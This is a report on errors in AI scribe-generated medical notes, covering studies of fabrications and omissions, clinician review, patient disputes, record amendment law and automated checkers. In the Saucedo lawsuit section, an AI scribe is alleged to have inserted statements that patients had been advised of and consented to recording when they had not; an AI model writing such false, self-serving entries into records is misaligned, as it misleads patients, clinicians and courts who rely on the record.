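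A patient disputing a line about her own symptoms has no such clues, because the note came from the right system at the right time. She can rely only on the trustworthiness clause of the business records exception, which puts the burden of proof on her. Much like a sub-postmaster facing a Horizon shortfall, she knows that the entry is wrong, but the organisation that made it holds the evidence that could prove this.

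## Errors in medical notes drafted by AI scribes

A patient who disputes a line in her notes has a stronger case if AI scribes often make that kind of mistake. Researchers have found errors in between 5 and 97 per cent of the notes they examined, depending on the standard they applied. Products and consultations also differ, but one experiment produced much of that range from a single set of notes by changing only the reviewer's instructions.

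### How a scribe turns speech into a note

The software first converts the recording into text, and at this step it can confuse words that sound alike, drop a short word or garble a number. In medicine, any of these errors can reverse the meaning. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning the test found no sign of a kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a research review, recognition errors can make notes less faithful, particularly for speakers from underrepresented groups.

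The software also has to work out who said what (speaker separation). When it gets this wrong, the note can record a doctor's warning as a patient's complaint. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives examples from a hospital pilot: one draft attributed a clinician's comment about a drug's side effects to the patient, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha et al., 2025) compared six scribes in Canada and found that extra speakers, side conversations and complicated conditions affected the accuracy of both the transcripts and the notes.

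A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note. Nearly all the scribes in the Canadian comparison used the SOAP format, which has separate sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes or measures (objective), the assessment and the plan. The model has to leave out most of the conversation, reword the rest and choose a section for each part. It can omit a diagnosis, record a proposed test as completed, or record a patient's description of a rash as something the doctor saw. It can also fill in a section that the conversation didn't cover, probably because language models learn to produce typical text, and a typical note includes an examination.

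Errors pass from one stage to the next. If the transcript contains the wrong drug name, a faithful summary will contain it too.

### The same consultations through three products

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Clinicians and actors had recorded 57 of the consultations as mock British primary care appointments, and another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

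The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 search every note twelve times, once for each of eleven kinds of error and once for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 passed the model's own filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements.

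Only 618 candidates remained, about one in ten. They appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The 618 include repeats, because two searches could find the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes is the safer figure because repeats can't inflate it.

Seven groups of errors each appeared in at least ten consultations:

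| What went wrong | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | An emollient cream, Cetraben, became cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note had only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
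| History written up as examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produced examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appeared as performed |
| Symptom details invented or reversed | 28 | 12 | The note mentioned disturbed sleep, which nobody had discussed |

Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex, and they calculated the date of "yesterday" from the day of the experiment. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 per cent. The planted details did not raise the overall figure. Notes from the researchers' own scripts had the lowest error rates, at 18.3 per cent with planted details and 13.5 per cent without, compared with 43.4 per cent for notes from the British recordings.

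Scribe A received written transcripts, so faulty speech recognition can't explain why 21.3 per cent of its notes contained at least one error. Every omitted diagnosis in the table came from Scribe A, which had received those conversations word for word. Scribes B and C, which received audio, had errors in 40.4 and 42.3 per cent of their notes, but the products differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the audio.

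Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, a study author, upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 that she saw. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors, which suggests that the models missed real errors. But together they turned down only one of 46 items, so clinicians may tend to agree with anything presented to them as a possible mistake.

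The researchers ran the study at their own company, Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that error rates need careful measurement. But they used none of their own products to measure the errors, and they published their prompts, model versions and findings so that others can repeat the work. They did not name the three scribes or release the notes, so outsiders cannot recalculate the figures for each product.

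### An examination by telephone and a splint nobody fitted

Scribes B and C both wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

The patient may have described the rash accurately, but by moving the description to a different section, the software falsely presented it as a doctor's own observation. A later doctor gives more weight to a rash that a colleague inspected than to one that a patient described over the phone, and may decide that nobody needs to look again. The hearsay rules also treat a patient's words and a doctor's own observation differently.

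The 42 findings of this kind came from ten consultations and represent about 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues could not calculate how often telephone calls produce these errors because their materials did not reliably show which of the other consultations were also remote.

The splint case comes from a single simulated visit. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately took it back, saying "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One of Scribe A's notes recorded "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar error. The researchers could not fit this mistake into the published categories of scribe error. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so the software did not invent it. The transcript also contained the full correction, but the model failed to treat it as cancelling the proposal.

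People often correct themselves when they talk, and a human note-taker would usually cross out the first version without thinking. One visit with about two distinct errors shows that an AI scribe can fail to do this, but not how often it fails.

### Why the instructions changed the count

The researchers next tested how much their own standard had affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, and changed only the instructions.

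Under the strict instructions, the model had to reject a candidate whenever it was uncertain, or when the candidate was a paraphrase, a normal documentation habit, a justified medical inference or clinically immaterial. Under the lenient instructions, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". The model verified 9.3 per cent of the candidates under the strict instructions and 79.0 per cent under the lenient ones.

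These percentages describe candidate errors, most of which were debatable by design, because the earlier searches had collected anything that might be wrong. The two sets of instructions lead to opposite decisions on doubtful cases. For example, a symptom under the wrong heading is usually defensible because the information is in the note, but a careful colleague would still fix it. The strict panel of models verified 4.3 per cent of such candidates in the sample, while the lenient review verified 88.5 per cent.

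The effect on whole notes was nearly as large. Claude Opus 5 found at least one error in 27.8 per cent of the sampled notes under the strict instructions and in 96.5 per cent under the lenient ones. The choice of model also mattered, though less. GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8 per cent of the notes under the same strict instructions. There is no answer key to establish the true rate. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had accepted, so the strict figure is best treated as a measure of errors that are hard to dispute.

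An error rate means little unless the reader knows what standard was used to count errors. A supplier that reports errors in 28 per cent of notes and a hospital that finds them in 97 per cent could be applying different standards to the same notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which a supplier's researchers lowered the rate for one set of notes from 35.2 to 9.1 per cent by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Comparisons between products also depend on the standard. Under the lenient instructions, Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking, and the gap between the products in the share of candidates verified narrowed from more than fourfold to 1.2-fold.

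Counting errors per sentence can also mislead. In one study linked to a supplier, fifty doctors found fabrications in 1.47 per cent of the sentences in AI-written notes. If a note has thirty sentences and the errors fall independently, the chance that it contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36 per cent. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that figure, but they could still affect a large share of patients.

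NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. No agreed standard exists for calculating this rate, so a supplier can meet the requirement with almost any number. In a lawsuit, each side could find a published rate that supports its case.

### What doctors found in their own notes

Taylor's pilot has the advantage of real patients. Thirty-one doctors at UC Davis Health used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

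The doctors found omissions in 18 per cent of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5 per cent, and details from the conversation that did not belong or that the scribe had attributed wrongly in 9.3 per cent. They gave 19 drafts, or 5.3 per cent, a score of 4 or 5 for at least one error. In one of these drafts, the scribe wrongly wrote that a patient had diabetes. In another, it instructed a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not planned. Taylor describes 94.7 per cent of the notes as free from significant errors, although about a third of the drafts lost marks for something.

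The pilot probably undercounted errors. The doctors had volunteered to try the software and chose which notes to rate, and most rated fewer than the twenty they had agreed to. They rated their own notes from memory, without comparing them with a recording. A doctor will notice a false diagnosis of diabetes much more easily than the omission of something the patient mentioned in passing four hours earlier.

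*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) explains that omissions are harder to spot than additions or wrong statements because the reader has to recall what is missing rather than recognise a problem in the text. Biro's team turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Junior doctors read these aloud with researchers playing the patients, while two commercial scribes drafted notes. The doctors then checked the 44 notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83 per cent of one product's errors and 54 per cent of the other's.

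Omissions made up only 23.1 per cent of the verified errors in the Fox study, a smaller share than in the Davis pilot. Much of the difference comes from the Fox study's method. Its strict panel verified 24.6 per cent of suspected fabrications but only 6.1 per cent of suspected omissions, because people can nearly always dispute whether a missing fact matters. The panel also excused an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. The two studies' results are much closer when measured as a share of notes, with omissions in 15.4 per cent of notes in the Fox study and 18 per cent in the Davis pilot.

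### How human notes compare

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so these figures don't show whether AI scribes have made medical records worse. Studies comparing doctors' notes with scribes' drafts have had conflicting results.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration. They gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher for every visit, and the AI notes scored especially poorly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

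*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in an outpatient clinic, had nearly the opposite result. It compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but scored slightly lower on accuracy, with 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83 for the clinicians' notes.

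The human notes in the two studies were written under different conditions. Reddy's note-takers worked from recordings with no patient in front of them, whereas the outpatient clinicians had appointments to run. Software could plausibly write a fuller note than a busy doctor but a poorer one than an attentive person with a recording. Both studies are small, however, and both used versions of the same scoring scale, which has a poor record. When two raters used it to score 220 emergency department notes in a 2017 study, the correlation between their scores was only 0.07, which is close to no agreement. Averaging over thirty raters reduces that problem, but eighteen pairs of notes allow little averaging.

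The most direct comparison of fabrications is in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025). Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, several of whom worked for Suki AI, compared notes from the company's scribe with notes physicians had written. According to Fox and colleagues, raters found fabrications in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of the physicians' notes for the same encounters. The raters answered a single question about fabrication for each note.

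Anyone who quotes the 31 per cent should therefore quote the 20 per cent as well. A test that finds fabrications in a fifth of physicians' notes may be counting many statements that most readers would accept. An unsupported sentence also means something different when a treating doctor wrote it, because the doctor may have read the patient's chart or noticed a limp that nobody mentioned, and can explain this if a lawyer asks. A scribe that works only from the conversation has no other source that could support the sentence.

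Some American hospitals employ human scribes to take notes for doctors. The emergency medicine review describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes scored about as well as human scribes' notes for adult patients but worse for children. A child's visit usually involves a parent too, which may make it harder for the AI to tell speakers apart.

### What official bodies found

Ontario's government tested AI scribes before approving them for purchase, and most made serious mistakes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the assessors' comments on the 20 approved suppliers.

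All 20 AI scribes produced inaccuracies. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the statement "no masses found", none of which was in the recordings. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two recordings, and six of them did so in both.

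Nine suppliers, or 45 per cent of those tested, submitted notes containing fabrications, but this is not the share of Ontario's AI-drafted notes that contain them. Two recordings are too few to measure any product's error rate. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are, because the suppliers ran the software themselves and sent in the notes. They had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but nobody could check whether a supplier had processed a recording several times and submitted the best attempt.

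The products won approval because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points available, or 4 per cent, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 30 per cent. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls could still have reached 437 points, well above the 371 needed. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the recommendation to give such criteria more weight. The software also did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, and the agency said it would look into whether future contracts could include this requirement.

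Patients in England gave the first warnings, telling local branches of Healthwatch, the patient watchdog, that scribes were putting errors in medical records. Healthwatch England then commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 personal accounts for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, a healthcare professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary, had to ask for a correction and was then told the error was "a typo". Another, who has a communication disability, did not recognise the account of what they had meant to say. A third found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

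Stanciuc reports further cases from the watchdog. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. A second left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The 44 people chose to come forward, so their accounts show what kinds of error occur but not how often. The poll does not give an error rate either, because it measured opinions. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. Its cases do show that some errors get past the clinician and into the record, which the laboratory studies could not show because they examined only drafts. But patients can report only the errors they notice, and nearly 90 per cent of poll respondents with a recent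 appointment were not aware of a scribe being used. The clinician may not have used one, or may have used one without mentioning it. The Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* reports that about 40 per cent of British GPs have used scribes.

### Which errors a later reader could detect

A careful reader can detect some errors from the note alone. After a patient reported a temperature of 37°C, one scribe recorded a measurement of 13.7°C, which is impossible in a living patient at a consultation. "Thumb spica applied" sometimes contradicted the plan in the same note, and another note attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, contradicting its own history section. An examination looks suspicious if the same note records a telephone consultation. However, a contradiction does not show which version is right.

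A reader with access to other records can catch more errors. Pharmacy records may show that nobody prescribed a drug listed in the note, such as the Prozac, and a missing result may show that a hospital never carried out a heart tracing. This works only if the other records have an independent source. If someone has already copied the scribe's mistake into the medication list, the list will match the note, and an AI system that later reads both could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

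Only the recording or transcript can reveal an error that is plausible and leaves no trace elsewhere. One note gave a patient's paracetamol dose as 500mg up to four times a day, when the clinician had said up to two 500mg tablets each time. Both are ordinary doses. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the scribe recorded that the clinician had explained them. If that patient later sued over a bleed, the note would be evidence of a warning that nobody gave. The line about the blood thinner is the same kind of error, since it reads exactly as a correct entry would.

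Omissions are the hardest errors to find. A finished note doesn't show where a symptom was left out, and even a checker with the transcript has to decide which of the many missing remarks mattered. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested how well AI models could tell notes with errors from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing.

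The recording also has gaps. A doctor may examine a patient without speaking, so silence on the recording does not prove that no in-person examination happened. In one mock consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors often give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the entry could lead them to withhold it. The recording shows that the scribe had no basis for the entry, but someone has to ask the patient again to find out whether the allergy exists.

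## Reviewing, disputing and correcting AI-written medical entries

Hospitals and US law both rely on the clinician who signs a note to catch the AI scribe's mistakes. According to Unutzer, in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, federal Medicare rules require whoever is responsible for a patient's care to review and sign each entry in the record. The signer is responsible for the note even if software wrote all of it. A doctor who signs a false line that leads to an injury can face a malpractice claim, just as if they had typed it.

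### What a signature shows

A signature is good evidence that a person adopted the text, but weaker evidence that they checked it against what happened. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, points out that sign-off protects patients only if the reviewer is competent to review the text and does so. It finds that published research establishes neither condition, since most studies of scribes in use measure time saved and reduced burden on doctors.

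Editing records give a rough idea of how doctors review drafts before signing them. In Taylor's hospital pilot, the supplier's data showed that doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words in a draft and left 143 of 960 notes unchanged. Some of the unchanged notes were presumably correct, and doctors may have read them closely before signing, but the data can't distinguish these from notes that nobody read.

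*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British GPs, including 141 current users of the technology. Of these users, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all the documentation it produced, while 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth of it or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. These answers cover only the errors that doctors noticed, not those they missed and signed off.

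Courts have had little opportunity to decide how much legal weight a signature on an unread draft carries. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, knew of no public malpractice case over an AI scribe, but one interviewee, a doctor and lawyer, said such lawsuits take a long time to surface.

### Drafts with planted errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss only if they already know the errors in the drafts. Biro, who led the comparison of two scribes using scripted visits, also ran such an experiment in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes those four. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.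 The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-written drafts, four of which were faulty. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought its drafts were safe to use.

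The experiment was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and the patients were fictitious. It also did not test how many of the same mistakes the doctors would have made when writing their own replies. The two-thirds figure may not apply to clinical notes. A doctor who signs a note has usually met the patient and can remember the visit, which should help them catch errors. But doctors needed only medical knowledge to spot an ill child in a message, and that knowledge won't help them notice that a patient said "wanted me off it" and not "stopped".

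*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects other measurements of human review. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of the omissions in a summary. In another, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8 per cent of the missing words in reports, with individual scores from 42 to 92 per cent. The radiologists had the easier task, because a missing word can stop a sentence from making sense.

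### Why good drafts get less scrutiny

Biro's team suspected that the drafts' general quality contributed to the missed errors. Fourteen of the 18 drafts contained no planted error, and people tend to watch a system less closely the more often it is right. The same could happen with scribes. Reading six accurate notes in a row gives a doctor no practice at finding errors and no reward for looking. Better software would produce fewer errors, but doctors might miss a larger share of them.

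The wording of a draft also hides where the software's interpretation was uncertain. If a patient says something unclear, a human note-taker may ask what she meant, but an AI scribe picks one meaning without flagging the ambiguity, a lawyer told Healthcare Dive. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), a commentary, describes tentative impressions becoming definite plans in the note, after which doctors ask fewer follow-up questions. Biro's team added that a plausible answer can stop a doctor from considering other diagnoses.

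Clinics buy AI scribes largely to save time, and careful review uses up some of the time saved. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) blames poor review on schedules based on the assumption that the AI got the note right and on productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, has warned that doctors may put less effort into review as they grow dependent on the software. Neither source presents measurements, but both describe conditions that Biro's experiment did not reproduce, because its doctors had no patients waiting.

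One partial remedy is to make each check quicker. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, every fact in an AI-generated summary now links to the clinical note it came from, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. A doctor can click on a doubtful statement instead of searching the chart. But the doctor must first doubt the statement, and the links don't reveal facts that the summary left out.

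### Three patients' disputes

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to AI transcription at her first appointment with a urologist. After kidney stone surgery in March 2026, she read the letter the specialist had sent to her family doctor. It said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green said she had never taken them. Cockburn (2026) reported the case for ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*.

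Gefen (2026) recounts in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could damage her claim. After she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the correspondence. The urologist could not establish how the mention of mushrooms got into the letter, but thought the error arose in dictation or transcription. The headlines attribute the error to the AI scribe, which is plausible but unproven. A recording might have shown whether the software misheard a word, invented the claim or transcribed a mistake in the dictation.

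Gail Renee Raphael wants the audio from her last appointment with her primary care doctor, a March 2026 telehealth visit that used an AI scribe. Her attempt to get it started an unusual legal fight, which Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes as a possible sign of litigation to come. The documents in the dispute include an order and an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case.

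In the third dispute, the patient objects to the recording itself. Jose Saucedo visited a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025 and says he learned from his notes that the clinic had recorded him with Abridge, an AI scribe. He filed a proposed class action in San Diego County Superior Court in late November, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

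According to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), Saucedo also alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements in the notes saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened. In the complaint, Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and asks for damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation, and these remain allegations.

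If the allegation is true, the consent line differs from an error such as a misheard drug name because it is a standard sentence about a legal fact, written in the clinic's favour and repeated across many charts. The clinician who signed the note would have known whether anyone had asked for consent and could easily have caught the error.

Saucedo wants stronger control over recordings, but the recording of his own appointment could be his best evidence because it might show whether anyone asked for his consent. According to the complaint, Sharp told him the file could stay on the supplier's servers for about a month before deletion. He sued about four months after the appointment, so the file had probably been deleted by then unless someone preserved it.

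### Amending a US medical record

The Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets American patients ask a provider to amend the records it uses to make decisions about them (section 164.526 of the federal regulations). The provider has 60 days to respond and can extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days.

The provider may refuse a patient's request to correct an entry if it considers the entry accurate and complete. It may usually also refuse if another organisation created the entry and can still act on the request. If the provider refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider can add a rebuttal. Later disclosures of the disputed entry must then include the exchange or an accurate summary of it.

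If the provider accepts the request, it must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. The rule does not require the provider to delete the original. Keeping it is useful because a surgeon who relied on the false blood-thinner line, or a patient who sues, may later have to show what the chart said that evening. But a reader in a hurry can still see the original line and miss the correction.

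Copies are harder to fix. The provider must make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. A US provider that learns of an amendment this way must amend its own records too. But providers can't notify recipients they don't know about, and an old letter may survive as a scan in another clinic's files. If Green had lived in the United States, her urologist's corrected letter would have been only the first step, because her family doctor already had the false one.

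Under the right to an amendment, the provider is also the first to judge whether the note is accurate. A patient who remembers the visit differently has to argue against a signed note, perhaps months after the clinic deleted the audio. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) recommends giving patients easy online access to their notes and telling them how to request corrections, but cautions against making them feel responsible for catching errors. Green and Saucedo both made their discoveries in a document that many patients never open.

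### What to keep, and for how long

The simplest way to help such patients would be to keep every recording, but Gerke and Simon explain that a voice can identify a person even after someone removes the name. A clinic that wants to share data without identifying patients may therefore have to alter the audio, or destroy it and keep only a transcript. If nobody checked the transcript first, clinicians could later compare it only with their memories.

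Recording can also make the medical history less complete. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms but does not want audio evidence of drug use. The patient gives in to pressure to be recorded and doesn't ask. Even an accurate scribe's note of that visit would omit the most important fact.

Lawyers who advise hospitals worry about litigation as well. James Flynn of the law firm Epstein Becker Green would decide what belongs in the medical record by asking whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Flynn accepts that other material can be useful for audits but warns that keeping too much creates its own legal exposure. Flynn's colleague Alaap Shah proposes sorting the material into three groups:

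| Material | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Content that a clinician has reviewed | The medical record |
| Drafts and advisory output | Separate storage, for as long as the retention policy says |
| System logs and confidence scores | Technical governance files |

The split would spare the next doctor from reading four drafts of the same note, and it does not itself require anyone to destroy anything. Its effect on disputes depends on how long the middle group is kept. If the limit is 30 days, a hospital could follow the scheme exactly and still have no draft to show a patient who asks in the second month. The table has no obvious place for audio, although a recording is the most direct evidence of what was said.

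Flynn's concern about exposure is real, but the evidence can help either side. A draft might show that the scribe wrote "cardiologist wanted her off the drug" and the nurse changed it to "stopped". A recording might prove that the patient did say "stopped", which would clear both the nurse and the software. A hospital that deletes everything early loses evidence that could support its own defence as well as the patient's case. Police departments face a similar choice over drafts of AI-written reports.

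HIPAA gives patients a separate right to see and copy records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. A clinic could argue that this excludes an AI scribe's audio recording of a visit, because doctors treat patients from the note and never replay the recording. A patient could answer that the note came from the recording, so every decision based on the note also depended on the recording. Neither argument is plainly wrong, and the rule doesn't settle the question because it was written before AI scribes existed.

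A clinic could limit both risks by keeping the audio until the patient has received the note and had a fixed period to object, and longer only if there is a dispute. This would have helped Saucedo, who read his notes and complained, but not the blood-thinner patient, who was injured a year after the visit, unless she had read the note and noticed the line.

### What automated checkers can do

Software can check a draft against its source far faster than a doctor can. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to check whether a patient's electronic record supports each statement in an AI-written text. The researchers tested it on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients. At least three clinicians reviewed each of the more than 13,000 statements in the summaries. Fox and colleagues report that the best version of the system agreed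 with the clinicians on 93.2 per cent of statements (95 per cent confidence interval 92.3 to 94.0). The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5 per cent, according to HLTH (2026).

This is a strong result for statements that are in the text, but a summary of thirty statements would still have about two disputed verdicts. The system also checks statements against the existing record, which suits a summary of old notes better than a note of a new conversation. A patient's new symptom won't be in her chart yet, so a checker needs the transcript to verify it.

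Omissions are much harder to detect, because the checker has nothing to look up. Fox and colleagues deliberately removed one fact from 298 of the 500 test notes in their benchmark. The checkers that answered yes or no to whether a note was accurate and complete flagged about 40 per cent of the notes with omissions and 32 per cent of the complete ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of an omission.

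Asking the same question eight times or rewording it did not produce a usable checker. Fox and colleagues also tested their company's production checker, whose instructions said that omissions were not errors, and found that removing that passage did not help.

Detection improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript first, then check the note for each one. In the blood-thinner case, the list would include "cardiologist wanted her off the drug by 3 May". This method caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete notes. Putting the same procedure in a single prompt caught 36.9 per cent, with 6.2 per cent false alarms. Both versions still missed most of the faulty notes, and they did especially badly when the missing fact appeared under another heading.

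On real notes from the three commercial scribes, the list method flagged 51.7 per cent of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4 per cent of those in which the earlier study had found no error. Some of the flags in the second group were probably right, because the earlier search was incomplete. Even so, a doctor who gets a warning on every fourth or fifth apparently sound note may soon stop reading the warnings.

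*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) supports the idea that the hard part is knowing what to look for. Clinicians listed the key facts that a summary should contain, and several AI models voted on whether each was there. The vote agreed closely with the majority view of seven physicians (Cohen's kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and did about as well as a single expert. But someone has to write the list, and doing that for every patient could take up much of the time an AI scribe is meant to save.

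Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks facts that may be missing from an AI-written hospital summary. Two clinicians independently reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.64 suggestions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. This was still clearly better than a rival method based on a general AI checker, which scored 3.32 and 0.68.

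### Whether labels change how people read

With an "AI-written" label, readers would at least know that AI wrote an entry, which they can't reliably work out themselves. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals judged replies to patients, ten by an AI model and ten by doctors. They recognised the AI's replies 73 per cent of the time but the doctors' only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

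Knowing that AI wrote a draft may not be enough to make people careful. The doctors in Biro's experiment were asked to edit AI drafts, so they presumably knew that AI had written them, but they still missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the same drafts unlabelled, so it can't show whether knowing helped a little, made no difference or encouraged misplaced trust.

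Markings that show the reader where to look seem more promising than a general label. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with their sources, and the software highlighted possible omissions and fabrications in a random selection of documents. With this help, all three identified a larger share of the true omissions, and they also marked more of them themselves. *CARE* acknowledges that three people on a test task are thin evidence.

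California requires health providers to disclose when generative AI has written a message to a patient about clinical matters. According to Gerke and Simon, the requirement does not apply if a physician has read and reviewed the message. The patient then gets no label because the physician is assumed to have checked the text, but most of the doctors in Biro's study failed at that step.

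## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

California requires police officers to label an AI-drafted report even after checking and signing it, a stricter rule than the one for doctors. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One, the best-known software for drafting these reports, in April 2024. Departments buy it mainly to save time. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes departments that struggle to find enough staff for basic functions. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments use AI to help write reports, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

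### From audio to a signed narrative

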